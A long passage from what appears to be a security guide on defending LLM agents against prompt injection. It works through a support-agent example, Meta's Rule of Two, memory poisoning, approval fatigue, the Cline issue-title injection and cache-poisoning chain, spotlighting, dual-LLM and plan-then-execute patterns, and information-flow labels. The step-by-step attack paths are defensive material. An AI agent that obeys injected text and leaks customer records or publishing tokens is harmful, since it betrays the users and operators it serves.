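With fetch_url gone, the shop next restricts send_email so that ordinary code fills in the recipient, who is always whoever opened the ticket. Meta similarly suggests that Email-Bot should write only to trusted recipients.

Sending replies only to the ticket's author doesn't stop theft when the author is the attacker. The attacker opens a ticket containing an injection, which makes the agent call lookup_customer with another customer's number and copy that customer's record into its reply. The code then sends the reply to the attacker, as intended. An unknown person who files a ticket is not a trusted recipient, and the limit doesn't restrict whose data the agent can send them.

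The shop must therefore also limit lookup_customer to the ticket author's own record, and code, not the model, must choose the customer number. This works only if the shop knows who the author is. If the ticket system accepts whatever name and reply address someone types into a form, an attacker can file a ticket in a victim's name, and the agent will look up the victim's record and send it to the attacker. The author should have to log in, and code should take both the customer number and the email address from the logged-in account. OpenClaw made the same kind of mistake with changeable sender fields.

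Under these limits, attackers can extract only their own records and can make the agent send messages only to themselves. They can still persuade the agent that a refund is due. OpenAI compares an agent in this position to a human support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it uses ordinary software to limit refund amounts. OpenAI recommends placing the agent under the same controls as a person in that job. For the shop, that could mean code that checks each refund against one of the customer's own orders, refuses to refund more than the customer paid, and refers large amounts to a member of staff.

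Putting fetch_url back would undo part of this repair. An honest customer might paste in a link to a parcel-tracking page that an attacker controls. When the agent opened the page, instructions there could make it look up the customer's record, which the new limit permits, and send it to the attacker in its next web request. The attacker would get one customer's data per ticket instead of the whole table.

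Like the original, the repaired agent reads untrusted text, sees private data and sends email, so a reviewer who stopped at the yes-or-no questions would reject both versions. Tracing the paths shows that the repaired agent, unlike the original, can send a customer's record only to that customer.

### When two properties are enough to do harm

An agent that passes the Rule of Two can still be dangerous. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because Meta's [C] includes changing state, while his own trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the ability to change state, even though an agent with that pair can do harm without seeing any private data.

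Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox (an isolated environment). Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

A version of the support agent that can only read tickets and issue refunds has two of the three properties if [B] means private data, so it passes. On Ayzenberg's reading it has all three, because a payment system is sensitive. His reply answers the objection, but two careful reviewers could reach opposite results because they disagree about what counts as "sensitive". It helps to add a column to the tool table recording whether misuse of each connected system would matter, and why. The shop's mail account counts as sensitive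 even if the agent can't read old mail, because customers would believe a request for card details sent from it.

Meta cautions that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, or against what it calls lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in a reply. Meta also says the rule doesn't replace least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs.

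Misinformation can sometimes do as much harm as a direct action. Suppose the support agent could read tickets and customer records but could only draft advice for an employee, which is the [AB] pair. An injection might lead it to report falsely that the courier had confirmed a parcel was lost. If the employee believed this and issued a $200 refund, the shop would lose as much as if the agent had issued it. However, the employee might notice the deception, and an attacker would have to fool a person for each refund.

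The [BC] pair is only as safe as the test for trustworthy input. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. Its developers filter everything that enters its context by author, and people review material the filter has wrongly excluded. A reviewer should ask how the filter determines who wrote something, and what happens if an attacker takes over an employee's account or an employee pastes in text from a website.

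### Memory and second agents

Meta applies its limit "within a session" and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. Starting a new session removes the attacker's text only if nothing carries that text over from the old one.

The support agent keeps notes in memory. Suppose that on Monday, in a session with no access to customer records, it reads a malicious ticket and saves a note saying to send refund reports to the attacker's address. On Tuesday an employee asks for a refund report. This session has access to records and email but involves no tickets or web pages. The agent loads its notes, looks up the customers and sends their records to the attacker. A reviewer who checked the sessions separately would have counted at most two properties in each.

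Splitting the work between agents can create the same gap. If one agent reads tickets and web pages and passes summaries to a second agent that can look up customers and send email, neither agent's list of tools shows all three properties, even though the combined system has them.

The reviewer should therefore apply the tests to the whole route text can take, using the map's labels for who could have influenced each note or summary. Tuesday's session then counts as having [A] once it loads the note.

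Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. An agent might start as [AC], browsing the internet without access to private data, then switch permanently to a configuration that can access internal systems but can't communicate externally. The attacker's text is still in the context after the switch, so the design depends entirely on blocking every route by which data could leave. Ordinary code has to make the switch, and the agent must not regain communication until the context has been cleared. The reviewer should also check for less obvious routes, such as saved notes that a later session could send, or links and images in the agent's reply.

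### Human approval as the exception

Some jobs need all three properties, in which case Meta requires approval or an equally reliable check. In Meta's hypothetical example, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal information, and the user confirms every reservation or payment. Web requests are probably too frequent to confirm one by one. For these, Meta proposes a limit in code that lets the assistant open addresses returned by trusted sources, but not addresses it has composed itself.

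An approver needs to see any data the action would send out, as well as the effect, resource and destination that OpenAI's guide for companies lists. When a check in ChatGPT called Safe Url detects that a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. For a refund, the support agent's approval screen could show the amount, the order, the account that will receive the money and any earlier refunds to the same customer. Ordinary code should take these details from the tool call and the shop's records, because if the model writes the summary for the approver, an injection can influence the summary as well as the action.

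Most of the evidence on how well people review agents' requests for approval comes from coding agents, and it isn't encouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% of permission prompts approved and argues that many of those approvals weren't meaningful reviews. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people reviewed carelessly because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands were probably safe.

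Hyrax reports a more informative test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier-based mode the default. A shell command is also harder to judge than a $200 refund.

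The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught is consistent with fatigue. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses near the start of a session, when people had seen few prompts and still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. It seems more likely that they didn't recognise the danger or didn't look closely, so asking for approval less often would solve only part of the problem.

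Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting the work done differently, but the figure still suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The shop would do better to ask for approval once per large refund than once per tool call.

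Before accepting an approval step shown on the diagram, a reviewer should look for evidence that it works, such as how many requests each approver handles in a day, what share they reject, and how many planted bad requests they catch. Approvers can't judge some requests from the screen, such as a command to install software whose code they haven't seen.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and so start the agent. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's account of what went wrong. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness, describes it in a post under the name adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. The path has four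 steps:

1. An attacker puts an injection in an issue's title, which the workflow copies into Claude's prompt. Claude runs a shell command that installs the attacker's software.
2. The software overfills the project's cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. GitHub deletes the oldest entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB, and the software saves altered files in their place.
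3. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files, which run with access to the tokens (secret credentials) for publishing Cline.
4. The attacker uses a token to publish their own version of Cline to its users.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the command every time. He reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, got no response, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. It remained available for about eight hours. Rizwan says it contained no malicious code.

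SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how that person obtained the token. Khan found signs of cache tampering in release jobs from 31 January to 3 February, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in. The weakness and the unauthorised release are well established, but the link between them is probable rather than confirmed.

A reviewer applying the trifecta to the issue-sorting agent would have found that the issue titles were untrusted content and that the shell and web tools allowed external communication. Whether the agent had access to private data is less clear. As Willison (2026) observed, it had no access to the publishing tokens, which limited the damage an injection could do directly. The only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. A reviewer who counted that key as private data would have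 predicted its theft, a much smaller harm than a malicious release.

Under the Rule of Two, the agent clearly had [A] and [C]. It also had [B], access to a sensitive system, because it could write to a cache that the release job trusted. Apart from the cache, it looked like the isolated agent in Ayzenberg's reply. Its GitHub permissions let it read the project and write to issues but not change any code, and each run took place in a temporary environment. A reviewer would therefore have missed [B] if the cache wasn't on the map.

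Source-sink analysis would have found the problem soonest, because a path from a stranger's issue title to a shell is alarming regardless of what secrets are nearby. Rizwan similarly compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user shell access. To judge how serious the path was, the reviewer would still have had to list everything the shell could write to and find out which other programs read it.

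Any one of several fixes would have blocked the attack path. Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and file-writing tools, keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing tokens, and publishing nightly versions under separate names with their own tokens. Cline removed the agent, stopped using caches in its publishing jobs, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

Cline told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had reduced exposure. But the nightly job's tokens could publish production versions too, so anyone who stole a token could publish directly to the registry without a maintainer's approval.

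## Checking that untrusted content cannot choose the agent's actions

The repaired support agent sends a customer's record only to that customer because ordinary code picks the recipient and the customer number. If the system prompt had instead told the model to pick them correctly, the diagram might have looked the same, but an injection could have overridden that instruction. The reviewer therefore records whether the separation is enforced or requested for every control meant to stop outside text from steering the agent. Separation is enforced if ordinary code limits untrusted content regardless of what the model outputs, and requested if it holds only when the model obeys.

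Reviewers usually assume that the model follows any injected instructions. This assumption also helps them distinguish enforced limits from other controls, because only enforced limits still hold under it. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a conference talk from Nvidia's AI red team, Lynch and Harang (2025) similarly advise developers to assume that attackers may control the model that drives an agent. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), OWASP's verification standard for AI also calls for application logic or a policy engine, not the model, to enforce access decisions.

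### Separation that depends on the model

The simplest kind of requested separation puts marks around untrusted text. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, describes a typical version. The developer states in the system prompt that tool results will appear between « and » and that the model must not follow instructions inside those marks. Code wraps each tool result in the marks before adding it to the context. Researchers call this family of techniques spotlighting. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after every tool result.

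The researchers who proposed spotlighting in 2024 reported that it cut successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). They also cautioned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Later results are weaker. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) measured the share of attacks that succeeded against three models:

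| Model | No defence | Delimiters | User's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% | 23.29% | 14.75% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 22.23% | 13.17% | 11.80% |
| qwen3-32b | 29.82% | 25.08% | 16.86% |

Delimiters helped all three models, though two of them only slightly, and repeating the request helped more. *AgentShield* (2026) found that the effect of spotlighting varied between models and that in one case it made attacks more successful. All these results come from fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people who could adapt their attacks to the defence produced 265 successful ones against spotlighting.

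Marks also don't help if the injection doesn't look like an instruction. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives the model no signal when an attacker's text resembles the rest of the document. For instance, a ticket could falsely state that a manager has approved a refund. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* says current defences largely miss such claims. However, it also cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that code had passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

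Role labels are a more systematic kind of marking. Developers send the model a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and a software library turns the list into one sequence of tokens. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO* that a well-written library prevents text in one message from escaping into another role. Code therefore enforces the labels, but it can't control how the model responds to them, and attackers can still write text that looks like the start of a new message. A reviewer who hears that "the API separates data from instructions" should take this to mean only that messages carry role labels.

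Developers train models to act on these labels. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources to determine which instruction prevails when two conflict. The system prompt usually ranks above the user, and the user above tool results. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea to work by Wallace and colleagues. But a model can learn the ranking and still violate it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can give too much weight internally to a lower-priority request.

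Chen and colleagues explain why one such training method left a weakness. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defended model, learned from examples with a second instruction inserted into the data. Training made the response to the real instruction more likely and the response to the inserted one less likely. To preserve general ability, it also kept the model close to its original behaviour on the same injected text. Since the original model was vulnerable to injected instructions, this pulled the new one back towards insecure behaviour.

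SecPO changes the point of comparison. An ideal model would respond to text containing an injection exactly as the original model responds to the same text without it:

π_ideal(y | x_injected) = π_original(y | x_clean)

Here π is the probability that the model gives response y to input x. The trainers made the injected examples themselves, so they have the clean versions and can calculate the right-hand side. They also trained the model on much stronger attacks found by an automated search. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and gave the attacker 800 attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability.

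This is a large improvement, and a shop should look for it when choosing a model. But a persistent attacker still succeeds on about one task in eleven, and anyone can file 800 tickets. The result also depends on developers labelling untrusted text. If the support agent's code pastes the ticket into the employee's message instead of labelling it as a tool result, the training doesn't apply. The reviewer can check for this in a logged context.

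A review should treat marking, labels and training as reasons to expect fewer successful attacks, but should still show the path from the ticket to the refund as open. It also shouldn't rank two products by their suppliers' published attack rates. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that defences of this kind work at different layers and that their results aren't directly comparable.

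### Six patterns that restrict the agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that the model may remain vulnerable and restrict the system around it. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, states the point more strongly, saying that designers should assume an attacker who gets any text into the context controls the reply and every later tool call. The original paper describes six patterns that apply the principle.

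In the action-selector pattern, the model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions. Code carries out the action and never shows the model the result. A shop's chatbot might have actions that give the customer a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. Text in a web page or database can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. The person making the request can still choose among the actions, so each one has to be safe for anyone who can write to the chatbot to trigger.

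In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees tool results only after its plan is fixed. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model first writes a plan with two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John's address with the body left blank. Code fixes the plan, runs the first call, and has the model fill in the body from the result. The code rejects any later attempt to change the tool or the recipient, so an injection in a calendar entry can neither add a step nor redirect the email. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the injection can still change the body of the email in any way, and the pattern does not protect against an injection in the user's own request.

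The plan gives more protection when it specifies more of each tool call in advance. DRIFT, one of the defences tested in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), checks calls against both a planned sequence of tools and a checklist of their parameters. Checking only the sequence would let an injection change a parameter such as the recipient.

Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the "map" step, code starts a separate model call for each file. Each call has no tools and returns only true or false. In the "reduce" step, either ordinary code or another model that sees only the checked answers gathers the files marked true and sends them. A malicious file cannot make the agent open other files or email a stranger. It can still be wrongly marked as an invoice, but its author could have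 achieved that by sending a fake invoice.

The dual LLM pattern is a more general version, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two years before the paper. It has a privileged model, which has tools but reads only trusted input, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes messages between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

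1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that the job is done.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

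The privileged model never sees the email or the summary, so neither can make it call a tool. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because code can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

The attacker can still control what is inside the variables. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives the example of a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an email and has access to the user's notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its draft, and the agent then sends the draft as planned, leaking the notes without any new tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about their email assistant, and add that a tampered draft could carry a further injection to the user's coworkers. The reviewer should therefore list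 what private data the quarantined model receives along with the untrusted text, and where its output goes.

Code-then-execute replaces the plan with a program. The model writes code that reads the calendar, has a model without tool access format the contents, and emails the result to John. A program is more flexible than a list of calls because it can include loops and conditions. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, implements the pattern and adds rules about which data may reach which tool. Without such rules, the calendar entry can still alter what John receives, as in plan-then-execute.

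Context minimisation deals with injections in the user's request. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text to try to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. Code then deletes the customer's message from the context, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The extra text can't affect the wording of the quote, though it could have affected the query. Willison wasn't sure he understood this pattern, but thought it would work if the returned data couldn't include any text from the original message.

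A supplier can claim any of these patterns in a diagram, so the reviewer needs to confirm them in the code.

| Pattern | Question to ask of the code | Sign that the pattern is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Does anything a tool returns reach the model? | The next model call includes a result or an error message |
| Plan-then-execute | Does code save the plan before the first untrusted read and compare every later call with it? | The comparison covers tool names but not recipients or amounts |
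| Map-reduce | Does each call receive one document, and does code check the type of its answer? | One call receives several documents, or the answer has a free-text field |
| Dual LLM | Can the contents of a variable enter the privileged model's context by any route? | A log, error or chat history passes the contents back |
| Code-then-execute | Is the program complete before it reads untrusted data, and which arguments can that data fill? | The model rewrites the program after seeing an output |
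| Context minimisation | What exactly does the final model call receive? | The query or its results repeat words from the user's message |

Logs help with all six. The reviewer can put an unusual but harmless word in a test ticket and search for it in every context the privileged model received. If the word appears, the separation leaks, but its absence is weaker evidence because a model may have paraphrased the text on the way.

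### One task under five designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten imagined applications. One is an assistant that searches a user's computer and acts on what it finds, for example by moving all tax-related PDFs into one folder. The attacker controls the contents or name of at least one file.

The simplest design gives the model a full command shell, so an injection in any file it reads could make it run arbitrary code. Asking the user to confirm each command adds little protection, because most users can't interpret the commands and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent. An action-selector with predefined commands is immune to injections in the files because the model never reads them, but the model then can't judge which PDFs are about tax, which is the task it was needed for.

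Plan-then-execute can leave an agent open to injection if the plan fixes only which commands the agent runs. For example, the model might commit to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive using only those commands. The plan would also have to fix the destination folder, and possibly the files.

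The paper's preferred design has a controller and one isolated model call per file. Each call answers a narrow question, such as whether the file is about tax, and code accepts only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file can get itself moved to the wrong place. The design works only for tasks that can be split into isolated calls like these. The paper acknowledges that some tasks can't be, and that the controller may have trouble planning others.

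The five designs show that naming the pattern isn't enough for a finding. Plan-then-execute was adequate for John Doe's schedule, where the plan fixed the recipient, but not here, where the dangerous choice was in an argument the plan didn't fix.

### Redesigning the support agent

With fetch_url gone, the shop used checks in individual tools to limit the three remaining paths. A dual LLM design also stops the ticket from reaching the model that chooses the tools.

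An employee asks the agent to deal with a ticket. Ordinary code, not the main model, calls read_ticket and gives the text to a second model that has no tools, no memory and no customer data. The second model returns two values: a category from a list of eight, such as "late parcel" or "wrong item", and an order number. Code checks that the category is on the list and that the order belongs to the logged-in customer who opened the ticket. If both checks pass, the main model receives the two values and the employee's request. It can look up the customer, write a reply and issue a refund, but it never receives the ticket text.

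| Path | What a malicious ticket could do before the limits and the redesign | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Have any customer's record sent to any address | Nothing, because the order must be the author's own |
| Messages in the shop's name | Have any text sent to anyone | Prompt a reply that contains none of the ticket's text |
| Undeserved refunds | Obtain repeated refunds of up to $200 | Make a false claim about one of the author's own orders |

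The redesign closes two of the paths and narrows the third. A customer can still falsely claim that a parcel never came, and the second model will return "late parcel". An injection gains the attacker nothing more than a lie would, so the shop needs the usual checks of the courier's records and the customer's earlier refunds before paying.

The separation prevents the ticket from giving instructions, but the ticket still supplies the order number, which determines whose record the agent opens. Security therefore depends heavily on how that number is checked. A check on its format alone would accept a stranger's order number, which could make the theft of customer records possible again.

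The design is also easier to review. A customer with five orders can produce only 40 combinations of category and order, so the shop can run the main model on each one several times and look at what it does, which would be impossible for every possible wording of a ticket.

Suppose a developer later adds a third value, a short "summary" of the ticket, so that the main model can write more personal replies. An injection can make the second model copy the attacker's instructions into the summary, which the main model then reads. This reopens all three paths wherever a tool has no limit of its own in code. The change might be one line in a list of fields, and the diagram would stay the same.

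Restricting the length or format of such a field gives limited protection. In another of the paper's applications, a programming agent can see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe, because a function's name can itself suggest a harmful command. The shop can get most of the benefit of a summary by storing it in a variable that code shows to the employee and never to the main model. A false summary might still mislead the employee but couldn't trigger a tool call.

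The redesign also assumes that the employee's request is trustworthy. Willison's proposal has the same weakness, because any untrusted text a user pastes into the chat goes directly to the privileged model. Support staff often quote customers, so the shop should let them refer to a ticket by number instead, and the reviewer should ask whether they do.

### False claims of separation

Suppliers often say a system has a "quarantined" or "sandboxed" model when it implements only part of the pattern. In the most common case, a model without tools summarizes the untrusted text, and code pastes the summary into the main model's context. This has the same effect as adding the summary field to the support agent. Output from the quarantined model remains dangerous however many further model calls it passes through, as Willison warned in 2023.

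Another common fault is letting the model revise the plan with untrusted content in its context. For example, an agent may read a web page, find that its plan no longer suits the task, and ask the model for a new one while the page is still in context. The page's author can then influence every later step, as in an agent with no plan. Developers add this feature because plans fail, so the reviewer should look for it even if the documentation says the plan is fixed. Revising the plan is safe if the model that revises it receives only checked values, such as "page not found", or if a person sees the new plan's recipients and amounts and approves it.

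Structured output can give false reassurance too. A reading model may have to return its answer in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, but the JSON may still include a field that accepts any text. An injection in that field will pass the format check, which only confirms that the field contains text. Each field needs to be limited to options from a fixed list, a number within a range, or a value that code can look up in the system's own records.

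Error handling is easy to overlook. When the reading model returns an answer outside the allowed list, a typical program sends an error to the main model and asks it to try again. If the error quotes the rejected answer, an attacker can get text to the main model by deliberately making the check fail. Retries should happen inside the quarantined part, and the main model should receive a fixed message such as "ticket could not be classified".

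The reviewer should also check what the two models share. If both write to the same memory, a note from the quarantined model can reach the privileged one in a later session. If both run through the same software framework, the quarantined model may have received the default tools by accident. A developer can check this in about a minute by reading the list of tools in a logged request, which is much better evidence than the component's name.

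### The cost in usefulness

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants much harder to build and less pleasant to use. He also thought the complexity was a security problem, because one mistake in a new feature could pass untrusted text to the privileged model. If a customer writes that the parcel is probably with a neighbour and that only the blue cup was broken, the support agent keeps only "late parcel" or "damaged item". Tickets that fit no category have to go to an employee, and a shop with unusual products may have many such tickets.

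In the database application that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model writes a query and ordinary code analyses the results, so text stored in the database never reaches a model. This also means the agent cannot check whether the results answer the question, so a user who asks which of two products will sell better might get a table that omits one of them.

Some more recent designs let slightly more information cross the boundary. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) addresses a limitation of variables that the privileged model can't read, which are enough for displaying a summary but not for a task whose next step depends on what the text contains. It proposes letting the quarantined model return values of restricted types, such as true-or-false answers or choices from a fixed list. The support agent's category is one such value. The developer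 has to know in advance which questions to ask, which is reasonable for support tickets but much harder for repairing an unfamiliar program.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but keeps it very short. Its Explore Agent reads everything but can't carry out privileged actions, while its Safe Agent has the tools but can't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 or 200 characters depending on the task. Because it sees the Safe Agent's progress, it needs to send only the missing information, not a summary of everything it has read. Code cuts off or blocks longer hints, a separate model screens every hint for injections, and a reminder tells the Safe Agent to treat hints as background information.

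The design was tested on AgentDojo and on 232 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, with injections added to the bug reports.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Two models with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
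| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The comparisons somewhat overstate Twin Agent's advantage. The two-model design that completed no tasks was stricter than Willison's proposal, because it had no way to tell the acting model what the bug was. Hu and colleagues also gave CaMeL fewer retries than its default to save computing time, which they say lowered its score from about 35%. The AgentDojo average also obscures a drop from 90.5% to 66.7% on the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program. Even so, halving the number of completed tasks is a large loss, and Twin Agent avoided most of it at about twice the running cost of the undefended agent on the software bugs.

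Those attacks were fixed in advance. Hu and colleagues then built a stronger one for the software bugs, using an automated search to find persuasive hints and an injection that made the Explore Agent forward them word for word. The forwarding worked every time. None of the hints fooled the Safe Agent in a single step, but over whole tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 cases succeeded again when repeated five times each, so the researchers attribute the original successes to randomness in the model. But an attacker can also retry, and the researchers accept that any successful attack is a security failure.

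In a review, the limit on hint length counts as enforced separation because code imposes it, but the Safe Agent is only asked to refuse malicious hints. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes short injections rarely work on the strongest models and has no formal guarantee. The limit applies to each hint separately, so an agent that takes 50 steps could receive a total of 5,000 characters from an attacker. This may partly explain why the attack did better over whole tasks than in single steps.

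The experiment on software bugs also treated the bug report as untrusted and the program's own files as safe, and the Safe Agent could read those files directly. In an open-source project, outsiders may have written some of them, so a reviewer would have to check the map before accepting that the hint was the only way untrusted content could reach the Safe Agent.

If the shop wanted more personal replies, it could replace the forbidden summary field with hints of this kind. A hundred characters can hold a stranger's customer number and an email address, so the shop would have to keep the limits in lookup_customer, send_email and issue_refund. With those limits, a hint that fooled the main model could produce a strange reply to the attacker, or a refund claim that would still have to pass the payment checks.

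## Tracking untrusted data through the agent

The redesigned support agent keeps the ticket's text away from the main model but lets an order number through. That is safe only if all the code that later uses the number treats it as untrusted. Information-flow control (IFC) tracks this by attaching a label to each value that records who could have influenced it and who may see it. When the agent combines values, the software combines their labels, and before each tool call the software checks the labels against a rule. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976 for ordinary programs.

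### A same-origin rule for agents

The simplest version puts one label on the whole context. Trail of Bits proposed it for browser agents as an extension of the web's same-origin policy. Code keeps a list of the origins (roughly, websites) whose content has entered the session. Every page the agent loads adds its origin, and every file counts as a separate one. The list determines which requests the agent may make:

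- With no origin on the list, the agent may contact any site.
- With one origin, it may contact only that site.
- With several, it may contact none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

In all three cases, code allows the request only when O ⊆ {r}, where O is the set of origins on the list and r is the origin the agent is trying to contact. This means that O contains nothing except r. An empty list passes for every r, and a list of two or more origins never passes.

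This would have stopped the cross-site theft that Trail of Bits carried out. The attacker's page would have been the only origin on the list, so code would have blocked the second site, where the user was logged in.

The rule is too strict for much ordinary browsing. An agent that had loaded one shop's page couldn't open another's to compare prices. Trail of Bits would count a web search as several origins and allow it only when the list is empty, so an agent could search but not open any of the results.

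In other cases, the rule is too loose. A stranger's direct message on Instagram has the same origin as the user's contacts, so an injection in the message could still make the agent send contact names through Instagram's own chat. Text the user typed has no origin, so if the agent loads an attacker's page, it could send that text to the attacker's site, the only site it may still contact. Trail of Bits lists the proposal among ideas that need further research.

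### Labels and how they combine

A finer system labels each value separately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the value. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the value.

If the agent makes a value z out of x and y, the label of z is

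ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where ℓ_x is the label of x, ℓ_y is the label of y, and ⊔ (pronounced "join") combines them. With each label written as (i, R), where i is T or U and R is the set of permitted readers, the join is

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is T only if both i₁ and i₂ are T, and R₁ ∩ R₂ is the set of people in both R₁ and R₂. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

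The check before a tool call uses the same labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. The label ℓ belongs to the context in which the model chose the call, and ℓᵢ belongs to argument aᵢ. A policy sets a limit π_f for the choice of tool and a limit πᵢ for each argument. Code allows the call only if

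ℓ ⊑ π_f, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i from 1 to n

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". If T is trusted and U is untrusted, T ⊑ U is true but U ⊑ T is false, so a limit of T rejects untrusted data. For sets of permitted readers, R₁ ⊑ R₂ is true when R₁ includes everyone in R₂.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies cover most tools. The "trusted action" policy, which suits tools like issue_refund, requires the choice of tool and any argument that matters to be T. The "permitted flow" policy, which suits tools like send_email, requires every recipient of the data to be among its permitted readers. Permitted flow alone doesn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it limits whose data the email can contain.

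Labels are harder to apply to a model than to an ordinary program. Code can track a number through a calculation, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used for a given output. The safe approach is to give the output the joined label of everything in the context. One untrusted ticket in the context then makes every later decision untrusted, and a strict policy blocks the rest of the job. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 37.0%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

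### How CaMeL and FIDES work

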